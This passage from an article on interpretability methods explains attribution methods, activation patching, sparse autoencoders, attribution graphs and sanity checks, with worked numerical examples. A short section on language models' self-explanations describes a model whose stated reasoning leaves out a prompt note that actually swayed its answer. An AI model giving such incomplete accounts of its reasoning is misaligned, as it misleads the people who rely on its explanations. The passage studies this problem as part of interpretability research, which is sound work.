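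One of their tests used a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs contributed −3%. In a related network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. The identical scores led the researchers to a design flaw that kept information about atoms from combining fully with information about pairs.

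Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree at (1, 1) but differ at (1, 0.5), where the example network outputs 0.5. With baseline (0, 0), both features are necessary for any output, so their Shapley values are equal, at 0.25 each. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 0.33 and x₂ 0.17, because x₁ is twice as far from its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar case and call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

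They also argued for their method from axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have. One is implementation invariance, which requires functionally equivalent networks to receive identical attributions. Later researchers found counterexamples to the claim that the original axioms uniquely identify integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that four other sets of axioms each uniquely identify it within a defined class of methods. The scores still depend on the baseline, as they do for occlusion, and these proofs don't establish which baseline to use.

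### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output itself, rather than a rate of change. It treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the network one layer at a time until all of it has reached the input features. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define the method by a conservation rule: the relevance in every layer must add up to the output. Many ways of dividing it satisfy the rule. One of those they propose gives each neuron i a share of the relevance of neuron k in the layer above:

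Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢₖ is the weight between them. The sum in the denominator covers every neuron h that feeds into k. A neuron that supplied a third of that sum therefore gets a third of Rₖ.

At (1, 1), the example network outputs 1, which LRP divides between the two features. Each feature supplies 1 × 1 = 1 of a total of 2, so each gets 0.5. This version leaves the bias out of the total. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that divides by the neuron's sum including the bias. That sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so each feature gets 1 and the bias gets −1. The features' scores then add up to the output only if every bias is zero. Two users can therefore report LRP scores for the same prediction that differ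 by a factor of two.

The results for the example network, with (0, 0) as the baseline wherever a method needs one, are:

| Method | Scores at (1, 1), where the output is 1 | Scores at (1, 0.5), where the output is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.33 and 0.17 |
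| LRP without the bias | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.33 and 0.17 |
| LRP with the bias | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and LRP without the bias match here because the network has only one neuron and the baseline is zero. They generally differ in deeper networks.

LRP needs extra rules for language models. Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Transformers move information between tokens by a step called attention, which multiplies values from other tokens by attention weights. The network calculates attention weights anew for each input, whereas ordinary weights stay fixed after training. LRP therefore has to divide relevance between two factors that both depend on the input, the values and the attention weights. An extension from 2022 treats the attention weights as constants, so the values get all the relevance.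 A 2024 variant, AttnLRP, gives each factor half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) warns that such rules can introduce errors where activations interact non-linearly.

Arras and colleagues compared such methods on subject-verb agreement. They had language models choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, used each method to explain the difference between the two forms' scores, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the highest scores in the explanation. They counted only sentences where the model chose correctly.

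| Method | BERT-base | GPT2-small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

The gradient matched AttnLRP on BERT but did little better than chance on Llama. On GPT2-small, ALTI-Logit, another method that divides the output, did best with 86.7%. Arras and her co-authors couldn't explain why the ranking changes between models, so a method's success on one language model is weak evidence that it will work on another. The test also assumes that the model relied on the subject, so a correct explanation would score lower if the model instead inferred the plural from a word such as "these".

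### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Class activation maps apply to convolutional networks, which slide small sets of weights across an image to detect patterns. Each set produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where its pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns may be as complex as parts of objects, and the grid still shows roughly where they are in the image.

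The original method, CAM, requires a network that averages each feature map to a single number and calculates the class scores directly from those averages. Its heatmap for class c is Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ, where Aᵏ is feature map k and wₖ is the weight from its average to class c. Most networks have other layers in between, so no such weight exists. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced it with an average gradient:

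1. Run the network on the image and take the score y of the chosen class.
2. Calculate the gradient of y with respect to every activation in the last convolutional layer.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of positions in the grid.
4. Add up the weighted maps and remove negative values: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
5. Enlarge L to the size of the image.

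Suppose a layer has two feature maps with average gradients of 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their activations are 4 and 5, the heatmap's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. Where the activations are 1 and 5, the sum is −0.5, which the method sets to 0. The heatmap is coarse because the grid is small, typically 14 × 14. The example network has no grid, so the method doesn't apply to it.

Selvaraju and colleagues used the heatmaps to draw boxes around objects. On the network VGG-16, with one guess per image, the error rate was 56.51% for Grad-CAM, 57.20% for CAM and 61.12% for the plain gradient. To use CAM, however, the researchers had to alter and retrain the network, which raised its classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%.

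The researchers also used Grad-CAM to help repair a biased model. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search, and the Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

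### Finding what makes a neuron fire

A heatmap shows where the relevant evidence is, but not what the network detected there. To find out, researchers study the neurons. The most direct approach is to run the network on many inputs, record one neuron's activation for each, and look for what the inputs with the highest activations have in common. Zeiler and Fergus, who introduced the sliding grey square, also developed a way to show which patterns in an image activate a given feature map.

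Another approach is to construct an input that excites the neuron. Simonyan and colleagues did this for the neurons that represent classes, by searching for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

S(I) is the neuron's value before the scores are converted to probabilities, and ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. The search starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction of the gradient. Training works similarly but adjusts the weights, which stay fixed here. λ sets the penalty for extreme pixel values. Without this penalty, the example network would have no best input, since larger features always give a larger output. With λ = 0.25, the best input is (2, 2), although a search from (0, 0) would stay there because the gradient is zero at that point. An input like (2, 2), which may lie outside the training data, shows what the neuron can respond to but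 not what usually activates it.

Language models have too many neurons for people to inspect one by one, so researchers often use another language model to describe them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A language model receives examples of text with the neuron's activations and writes a description of what the neuron responds to. Researchers then score the description by using it to predict activations and comparing these with the real ones. As the paper's title states, such scores do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones, which is a reason for caution about them.

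### Activation patching

A neuron may respond to a concept without affecting the output. Arras and colleagues make the same point about probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to detect information in a network's activations. A probe shows that the information is present, but only as a correlation. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers intervene. In activation patching, they move an internal value from one run to another:

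1. Run the network on an input A and store its activations.
2. Run it on a similar input B that leads to a different output.
3. Run it on B again, but overwrite one activation with the stored value from A.
4. Measure how far the output moves from B's original output towards A's.

In the example network, let input A be (1, 1) and input B be (0, 0). The hidden neuron's activation is 1 on A and 0 on B. Replacing B's activation with A's changes the output on B from 0 to 1, so all of the difference between the two outputs passes through this neuron. If the network had two such neurons and each supplied half of the output, patching one would change the output on B to 0.5.

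Large networks have many parallel routes, and researchers use patching to find the ones that matter for a task. The parts on those routes form a circuit. In a related technique, ablation, researchers set an activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, which removes the information it carried about the current input. Arras and colleagues note that finding circuits by intervention takes considerable manual work, and that an automated version, ACDC, can miss parts of the circuit.

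Patching and input perturbation both involve changing something and observing the output. But patching changes a value inside the network, so it can test a claim such as "this neuron carries the subject's number" without changing the input text.

### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Researchers who looked for the meaning of single neurons often found neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which are called polysemantic. The main proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the network can't give each concept its own neuron, so it represents each as a direction, a particular combination of activations across several neurons. A layer can contain both polysemantic neurons and neurons with one meaning, perhaps for the most important or frequent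 concepts.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations may be negative, and has to represent three concepts. It can assign them three directions at equal angles:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts and neuron 2 to two of them, so neither represents a single concept. But the next layer can still distinguish them. To detect A, it multiplies the two activations by A's pair of numbers and adds the products. The result is 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or only C is, and a rectified linear unit turns −0.5 into 0. If A and B occur together, their detectors each return 0.5 instead of 1, because the two concepts interfere. This interference does little harm if most concepts are absent most of the time.

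*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) recounts how Anthropic tested the superposition hypothesis on small networks trained on artificial data. Because the researchers knew exactly which concepts the data contained, they could check how the networks stored them. When there were more concepts than neurons, the networks packed the concepts into overlapping directions. However, superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* points out that neurons can become polysemantic incidentally, and that some may be polysemantic in a randomly initialised network before any training.

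### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions rather than neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of values, few of which are active at once. Researchers call these values features, so the term "internal features" helps to distinguish them from input features. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the calculation, which in simplified form is

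h = max(0, zW₁ + b) and ẑ = hW₂

The list z contains the layer's d activations, and h contains m internal features, with m larger than d. W₁ and W₂ are the autoencoder's weights, and ẑ is its attempt to reconstruct z from h. A common version trains the autoencoder to minimise

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σⱼ hⱼ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few features. For the two neurons above, a successful autoencoder would have three internal features, one for each concept. When only A is present, it would turn the activations (1, 0) into (1, 0, 0). Training doesn't use concept labels, so researchers still have to label each feature by examining the inputs that activate it, as they do for neurons.

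*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that automated measures rated internal features as easier to interpret than directions from other methods. In a task where a model has to identify the indirect object of a sentence, intervening on these features also located the cause of the model's answer more precisely than earlier methods had.

The reconstruction is never perfect, and small errors matter in a capable model. One way to measure the loss is to swap the reconstruction into the model and find the point in training when the original model performed equally well. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for GPT-4, in which an autoencoder with 16 million internal features replaced the activations of a single layer. The altered model performed only as well as GPT-4 did after 10% of its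 training computation. An explanation based on those features therefore omits much of what the layer contributes.

### Attribution graphs

Sparse autoencoders identify internal features but not how one leads to another. An attribution graph shows these steps for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the method at Anthropic for transformers, whose layers contain attention and a block of ordinary neurons. They build a graph as follows:

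1. Train a "cross-layer transcoder", a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It doesn't reconstruct activations from themselves, but predicts the outputs of the neuron blocks from their inputs. Each of its internal features takes input at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Replace the neuron blocks with the transcoder to get a "replacement model".
3. For the chosen prompt, add correction terms that cancel the transcoder's errors, and fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. The corrected model's output now matches the original exactly on this prompt.
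4. Calculate the strength of every connection between active features as A = a × w, where a is the activation of the earlier feature and w is the combined weight of the paths from it to the later one.
5. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output.
6. Label and group the remaining features, and test the graph by changing features in the original model.

The third step simplifies the calculation because, with attention fixed, the total input to each feature is the sum of its incoming connections. A researcher can therefore trace an output back without the approximations that LRP needs for neurons. The fifth step is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. With the default settings, it removes about nine-tenths of the features and connection points and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

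In one example, a model given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path passes through features for the word, then through features that favour its first letter in the right position, and ends at "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym.

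Without the corrections, the largest replacement model for a small 18-layer transformer predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues restricted the test to prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The corrections make the outputs match, but the two models may still compute them differently, which is why the tests in step 6 matter. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it.

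The method uses the model's weights and activations, so outside researchers can apply it only to models with downloadable weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for generating attribution graphs on popular open-weight models.

### Reading weights without an input

Every method described so far explains what happens on particular inputs. The weights are the same for all inputs, so a researcher can also study them without running the network. The decompositional rule extractors of the 1990s worked this way, and so did the researchers who found a neuron for nationality by inspecting weights in the family-tree network.

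Large networks are much harder to interpret. A weight between two polysemantic neurons links several concepts to several others, and its value doesn't show which of these links matter. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Internal features help only partly. Ameisen and colleagues studied the weights between features in their replacement model, which apply to every prompt, and found them often harder to interpret than the graphs for single prompts. This is because interference creates connections between features that have little to do with each other. A graph for one prompt avoids much of this problem because it includes only the features active on that prompt. Studying the weights did work for the circuits that add small numbers.

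### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition divides the weights into parts that might each carry out one step of the computation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the reasoning: training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, so it is natural to look for them there. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, which represents all the network's weights θ as a sum of components:

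θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

This condition alone isn't enough, because countless sets of components have the same sum. The example network's weights, (1, 1), could be split into (1, 0) + (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, 0.5). So the method also requires each input to need as few components as possible. On the input (2, 0), the network outputs 1. With the first split, removing (0, 1) leaves the output at 1, because that component only affects x₂, which is 0. With the second split, removing either half reduces the output to 0. The first split is better because this input needs only one of its components.

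Parameter decomposition thus explains weights but is not a weight-only method, since researchers have to run inputs to find out which components each one needs. The first version used gradients to estimate this. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the search more practical with smaller components and a different way to estimate their importance. Bushnaq and colleagues developed it further and applied it to a full, though small, language model with 67 million parameters. Their method writes each matrix of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

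W ≈ Σ U꜀V꜀ᵀ

Each piece c measures how strongly one pattern, V꜀, is present in the incoming activations, and adds another pattern, U꜀, to the output in proportion. A second network learns to estimate how important each piece is on each input. Training then removes unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, and adjusts the decomposition to keep the output the same. Some removals are random and others are chosen to do as much damage as possible. Removing all the unimportant pieces together would be too weak a test, because two active pieces with opposite effects could cancel out and appear unimportant.

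The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues had 9,972 pieces in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token. With all the pieces in place, the decomposed model performed as well as the original had after 82% of its training computation, but this fell to 12% when only the pieces with some importance on each input were kept. The decomposed model also withstood only moderately harmful removals. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of removals, its output differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure, and after 160 steps by 25.3. The 205 pieces therefore account for only part of what the model does on a token.

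### Networks with few non-zero weights

Researchers can also train a network so that its weights are easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models for Python code this way. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a network has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

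The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, while fixing every activation outside the circuit at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models with the same overall performance. Removing only the circuit severely impaired performance on the task.

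The circuit for closing a string has 12 parts and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, attention uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model predicts. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted by hand and used activation patching to check their descriptions.

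Gao and colleagues found the circuit by running the model on examples of the task, so this was not a weight-only analysis either. But the circuit's two neurons and the attention channels they feed have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. They therefore think that someone could trace such a circuit from the weights without examples of the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tries to explain single weights, and succeeds for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones.

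Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. To explain existing dense models, the team trains a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. Researchers can then look for circuits in the sparse model instead of the dense one, although the results so far are preliminary.

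## Where the line between the two kinds falls

To call an explanation model-driven is to say that someone looked inside the network to produce it. It is easy to assume two further things: that the explanation would change if the internals changed, and that it describes the internals. Neither follows. The two labels mix three questions, and one method can have different answers to each:

- Access: what does someone need to see in order to compute the explanation?
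- Dependence: what would have to change for the explanation to change?
- Subject: what does the explanation describe?

| Method | Access | Dependence | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Inputs and outputs | The function | Effect of input features on the output |
| Gradient | Weights and activations, or many queries | The function | Sensitivity of the output to input features |
| LRP | Weights and activations | The function and how the network computes it | Input features' shares of the output |
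| Activation patching | Activations | The function and how the network computes it | Role of internal parts |

"The function" here means the complete pairing of inputs with outputs. On all three questions, occlusion is data-driven and activation patching is model-driven. LRP needs the internals and depends on them, but its subject is the input features. The gradient is model-driven only in access, and it can also be computed without the internals. Some methods depend on more than the network. Conditional Shapley values, for example, also change with the data, because they replace removed features with values that fit the remaining ones.

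In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024), the philosopher Tim Räz similarly separates subject from means, classifying explanations both by the part of machine learning they explain and by the part they use to explain it. He distinguishes the function from the model that computes it, and points out that people affected by a decision may not care about the model's parameters but still benefit from an explanation that uses them. His scheme does not treat dependence separately, although dependence determines what an explanation can be evidence for.

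### Implementation invariance

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, even if their internal parts differ. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) proposed that attributions should ideally depend only on the function a network computes, and a year later Sundararajan and colleagues made this an axiom called implementation invariance. They gave two reasons. First, attribution means assigning credit for an output to the input features, which doesn't involve the implementation. Second, a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and its random starting values may determine which one training reaches. Any resulting differences in attributions would be due to chance.

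They illustrate the axiom with two networks:

f₁(x) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

f₂(x) = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The networks subtract the 1 at different stages, but their outputs always agree. On the input (3, 1), both return 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. LRP without the bias gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f₁ but 2 and −1 for f₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list SHAP among the methods that satisfy the axiom, along with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

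A twin of the example network shows what the axiom requires and what it leaves out. The original has one hidden neuron, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), whose activation is the output. The twin has two more:

g(x) = h₁ + h₂ − h₃, where h₂ = h₃ = max(0, x₁)

The extra neurons always have equal activations, so they cancel and g(x) = f(x) everywhere. These are the results at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline where a method needs one:

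| Measurement | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion scores | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Output with h₁ set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with h₂ set to 0 | No such neuron | 0 |
| Output with h₃ set to 0 | No such neuron | 2 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each rectified linear unit. In the twin, it keeps the contribution of x₁ through h₂ but discards the one through h₃ that cancels it, so x₁ gets twice the score of x₂ although the function treats them alike. LRP without the bias gives x₁ and x₂ a score of 0.5 each in both networks. LRP satisfies the axiom on this pair but fails it on f₁ and f₂, so agreement on one pair doesn't establish invariance.

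The objection to implementation invariance is that an explanation of how a network computes its output should differ when the computation differs. An engineer who described the twin exactly as she described the original would leave out two neurons, and anyone who relied on her description and deleted h₂ to save memory would break the network. This is a good reason not to apply the axiom to every explanation, but Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the axiom only for attributions, and they concede that their method doesn't address "the logic employed by the network". An explanation should be the same for both networks if it describes the function they compute, but not if it describes the mechanism.

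An explanation can depend on the mechanism and still be wrong about it. Suppose a researcher runs the twin on (0, 0) and patches in the activation of h₂ from (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1, as it does when she patches h₁, so she might conclude that h₂ accounts for the whole difference between the two runs. But patching h₂ and h₃ together doesn't change the output.

Language models also have functionally equivalent versions. Their activations are lists of numbers, and someone can rotate the axes those numbers refer to and adjust the neighbouring weights so that every output stays the same. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, did this to five models and tested a common method for counting how many directions stand out in a set of activations. The method shuffles each coordinate's values separately and compares the result with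 the real activations. Rotation leaves the overall spread of the real activations unchanged but alters the shuffled version. In a control that isolated this effect, the count changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases.

Karasan also used the count in a procedure that judges whether a retrieved text contains the evidence for an answer. Rotation changed a median of 26% of the judgements, while repeating the procedure with new random shuffles and no rotation changed none of 1,200 judgements. Alternative scores that don't depend on the choice of axes distinguished the two kinds of text about equally well. Karasan's requirement is conditional in the same way as above. A measurement has to be invariant if someone presents it as a property of the function, but not if it describes one particular set of internal coordinates.

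### Results available from either kind of access

Software computes a gradient from the weights, but the result depends only on the function the network computes. A user with no access to the weights can estimate it by raising one feature slightly and running the network again. In the example network at (1, 1), a step of 0.01 gives a gradient of 1, the same as backpropagation. The same scores are therefore model-driven if they come from backpropagation and data-driven if they come from queries.

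The practical difference is the amount of computation. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating the gradient takes 150,529 queries, while backpropagation takes one backward pass. The estimate fails if the interface rounds its outputs too coarsely to show the effect of a small step.

The invariance of gradients has one small exception. The function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its gradient is 1 everywhere. But each rectified linear unit has a kink at x = 0, where software usually sets the derivative to 0. With this convention, backpropagation returns 0 at that point, whereas it would return 1 for a network that outputs x directly.

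In a linear model, the two kinds of explanation coincide if the model applies its weights in a single step. For f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1, three queries are enough to recover the bias and both weights. The bias is f(0, 0) = 1, and subtracting it from f(1, 0) = 3 and f(0, 1) = 4 gives the weights, 2 and 3. At (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), occlusion, Shapley values, integrated gradients and the gradient all give these weights as scores. The two kinds differ if the model applies a weight in several steps. For example, a network could compute the same function by multiplying x₁ by 4 in one layer and by 0.5 in the next, and queries would reveal the product but not the two factors.

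TreeSHAP works on decision trees, which make predictions by testing features in sequence. It reads the tests and branches directly, so its access is model-driven. In one version, the user supplies background examples to stand in for missing features, and TreeSHAP returns the same marginal Shapley values that querying the model would give much more slowly. It is reasonable to call these values data-driven if the label refers to what they depend on rather than what TreeSHAP accesses.

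Another version of TreeSHAP uses no background examples. When a feature is missing, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training examples took each branch. Suppose three of eight training examples are at (0, 0), three at (1, 1), and one each at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Two trees compute "and". One checks x₁ first and the other checks x₂ first, and each checks the other feature only if the first is 1. At (1, 1), this version gives x₁ a score of 0.44 and x₂ 0.19 for the first tree, and the reverse for the second. Marginal Shapley values, with the eight examples as background, are 0.31 for each feature in both trees. So TreeSHAP's scores can depend on how the function is implemented when it runs without background examples, but not when it uses them to compute marginal Shapley values.

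### TCAV and DiffCAM

The 2021 survey's scheme counts concept-based methods as data-driven. The best known of these is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced as a way to interpret a network's "internal state". A user can apply it as follows, in a version that *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes:

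1. Collect images that show a concept, such as stripes, and images that don't.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction from "no stripes" to "stripes" is the concept activation vector.
4. For each image that the network classifies as, say, a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move in that direction.
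5. Average the results, and test whether the average differs from the one for random images.

TCAV is a model-driven method by the definition in terms of evidence, because its second step needs activations and its fourth needs gradients from inside the network. It may look data-driven because the user contributes data in the first step. Its result also depends on the implementation. In the example network, the concept "x₁ is present" can have (1, 0) as an example and (0, 0) as a counterexample. The original's hidden neuron is 0 on both, so no classifier can separate them and there is no concept vector. In the twin, h₂ and h₃ are 1 on the example and 0 on the counterexample, so the concept has a vector. Moving along it raises both neurons equally and leaves the output unchanged, so the score is 0.

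In *DiffCAM*, Li, Zhao and colleagues call their heatmap method "data-driven", a name that is misleading in a different way. Like other class activation maps, DiffCAM computes a weighted sum of the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer. It chooses the weights by finding the direction that best separates the image's activations from those of a group of reference images. Li and colleagues give the example of a student who failed a language test in which passing depends mostly on writing. The student writes as well as the average student who passed but reads much worse, so DiffCAM would attribute the failure to reading.

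DiffCAM needs the network's activations, so it too is model-driven in the access it requires, but it doesn't use the network's prediction. Replacing the final layer could change the network's answer without changing the heatmap for the same reference images. The heatmap shows how an image differs from the reference images in the network's internal representation, which is not quite the same as why the network classified it as it did. The two are often close in practice. When Li and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels with values from their surroundings, the drop in the predicted probability was competitive with that for Grad-CAM and similar methods.

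### A language model's account of itself

A user can also ask a language model to explain its answer in words. This requires no access to the internals, but the result isn't a data-driven explanation, because nobody has compared the model's outputs on different inputs. The explanation is itself an output, though it is often about the internal computation. For example, a model that has added 36 and 59 may write that it added the units, carried the one and then added the tens.

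Functional equivalence creates a problem for such claims. Two equivalent language models give the same outputs on every prompt, including a request to explain how they reached an answer. Suppose one model adds two numbers by carrying the one, while the other works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately and then combines them. Both produce the explanation "I carried the one," which is true only of the first. A researcher therefore can't use the explanation to determine which of the two models she has. She needs evidence from inside the model, such as the results of activation patching.

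Claims about the input are easier to check. Suppose a prompt contains a multiple-choice question and a note that a professor favours answer C, and the model chooses C. If it chooses B once the user deletes the note, the note affected the answer. If the model's explanation for choosing C doesn't mention the note, it has left out a cause, however sensible its reasoning looks. This is an ordinary perturbation test, and it would show the note's effect even if the model had written no explanation.

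### Explanations that depend only on the input

To be useful, a data-driven explanation must depend on the network as well as the input, so describing it as dependent on the input alone is imprecise. An edge detector, for example, uses only the input. It marks sharp changes of brightness in a photograph, and its map is the same whether a network labels the photograph "dog" or "cat", so the map contains no information about the network.

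Adding the network's output for that one input does very little to distinguish the network from others. The example network returns 1 at (1, 1), but so does a network that returns 1 for every input. Occlusion tells the two apart because it also uses the outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0). A data-driven explanation thus depends on the model through its outputs on several inputs.

Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, define an explanation as a function g(x, y) of an input x and the model's output y. One of their examples is a text that explains the label "broccoli" by the plant's green colour, flowering head and thick stem. Someone could write that text for any network that gave this label, including one that had responded to the plate instead of the broccoli. Wolf and colleagues specify that g must be specific to one model, but their definition of a "valid" explanation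 doesn't enforce this. It requires only that some function t can recover the model's output from the explanation. A copy of the input passes, because t can be the model itself.

### The randomisation tests

Researchers can test whether a heatmap depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the real labels. If, for example, a heatmap of a scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

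The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. Those from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when no trained weights were left, and they also looked the most like the output of an edge detector. All four methods are model-driven in access, so looking inside a network doesn't guarantee that the result depends on what the network has learned.

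Integrated gradients had a mixed result. A bird's outline was still visible in the heatmap of a photograph after the researchers had randomised many layers. One reason is that the method multiplies an average gradient by the input's difference from the baseline, so the input's shape shows even if the gradient is noise. But randomisation did scramble the signs of the scores. The rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost immediately when the researchers kept the signs, and stayed higher when they ignored them.

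*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had influenced the results. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct heatmap for a trained network highlights the digit, and a heatmap for a random network may do so too. The two heatmaps can therefore match, and the method can fail the test, even if it is sensitive to the weights.

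To avoid this, they designed tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group. The gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted both photographs for the random network, but only the espresso for the trained one. So guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, at least on some tasks. That doesn't make it reliable on ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues found almost no response. Its scores for the twin network also call for caution, because they changed when the function did not.

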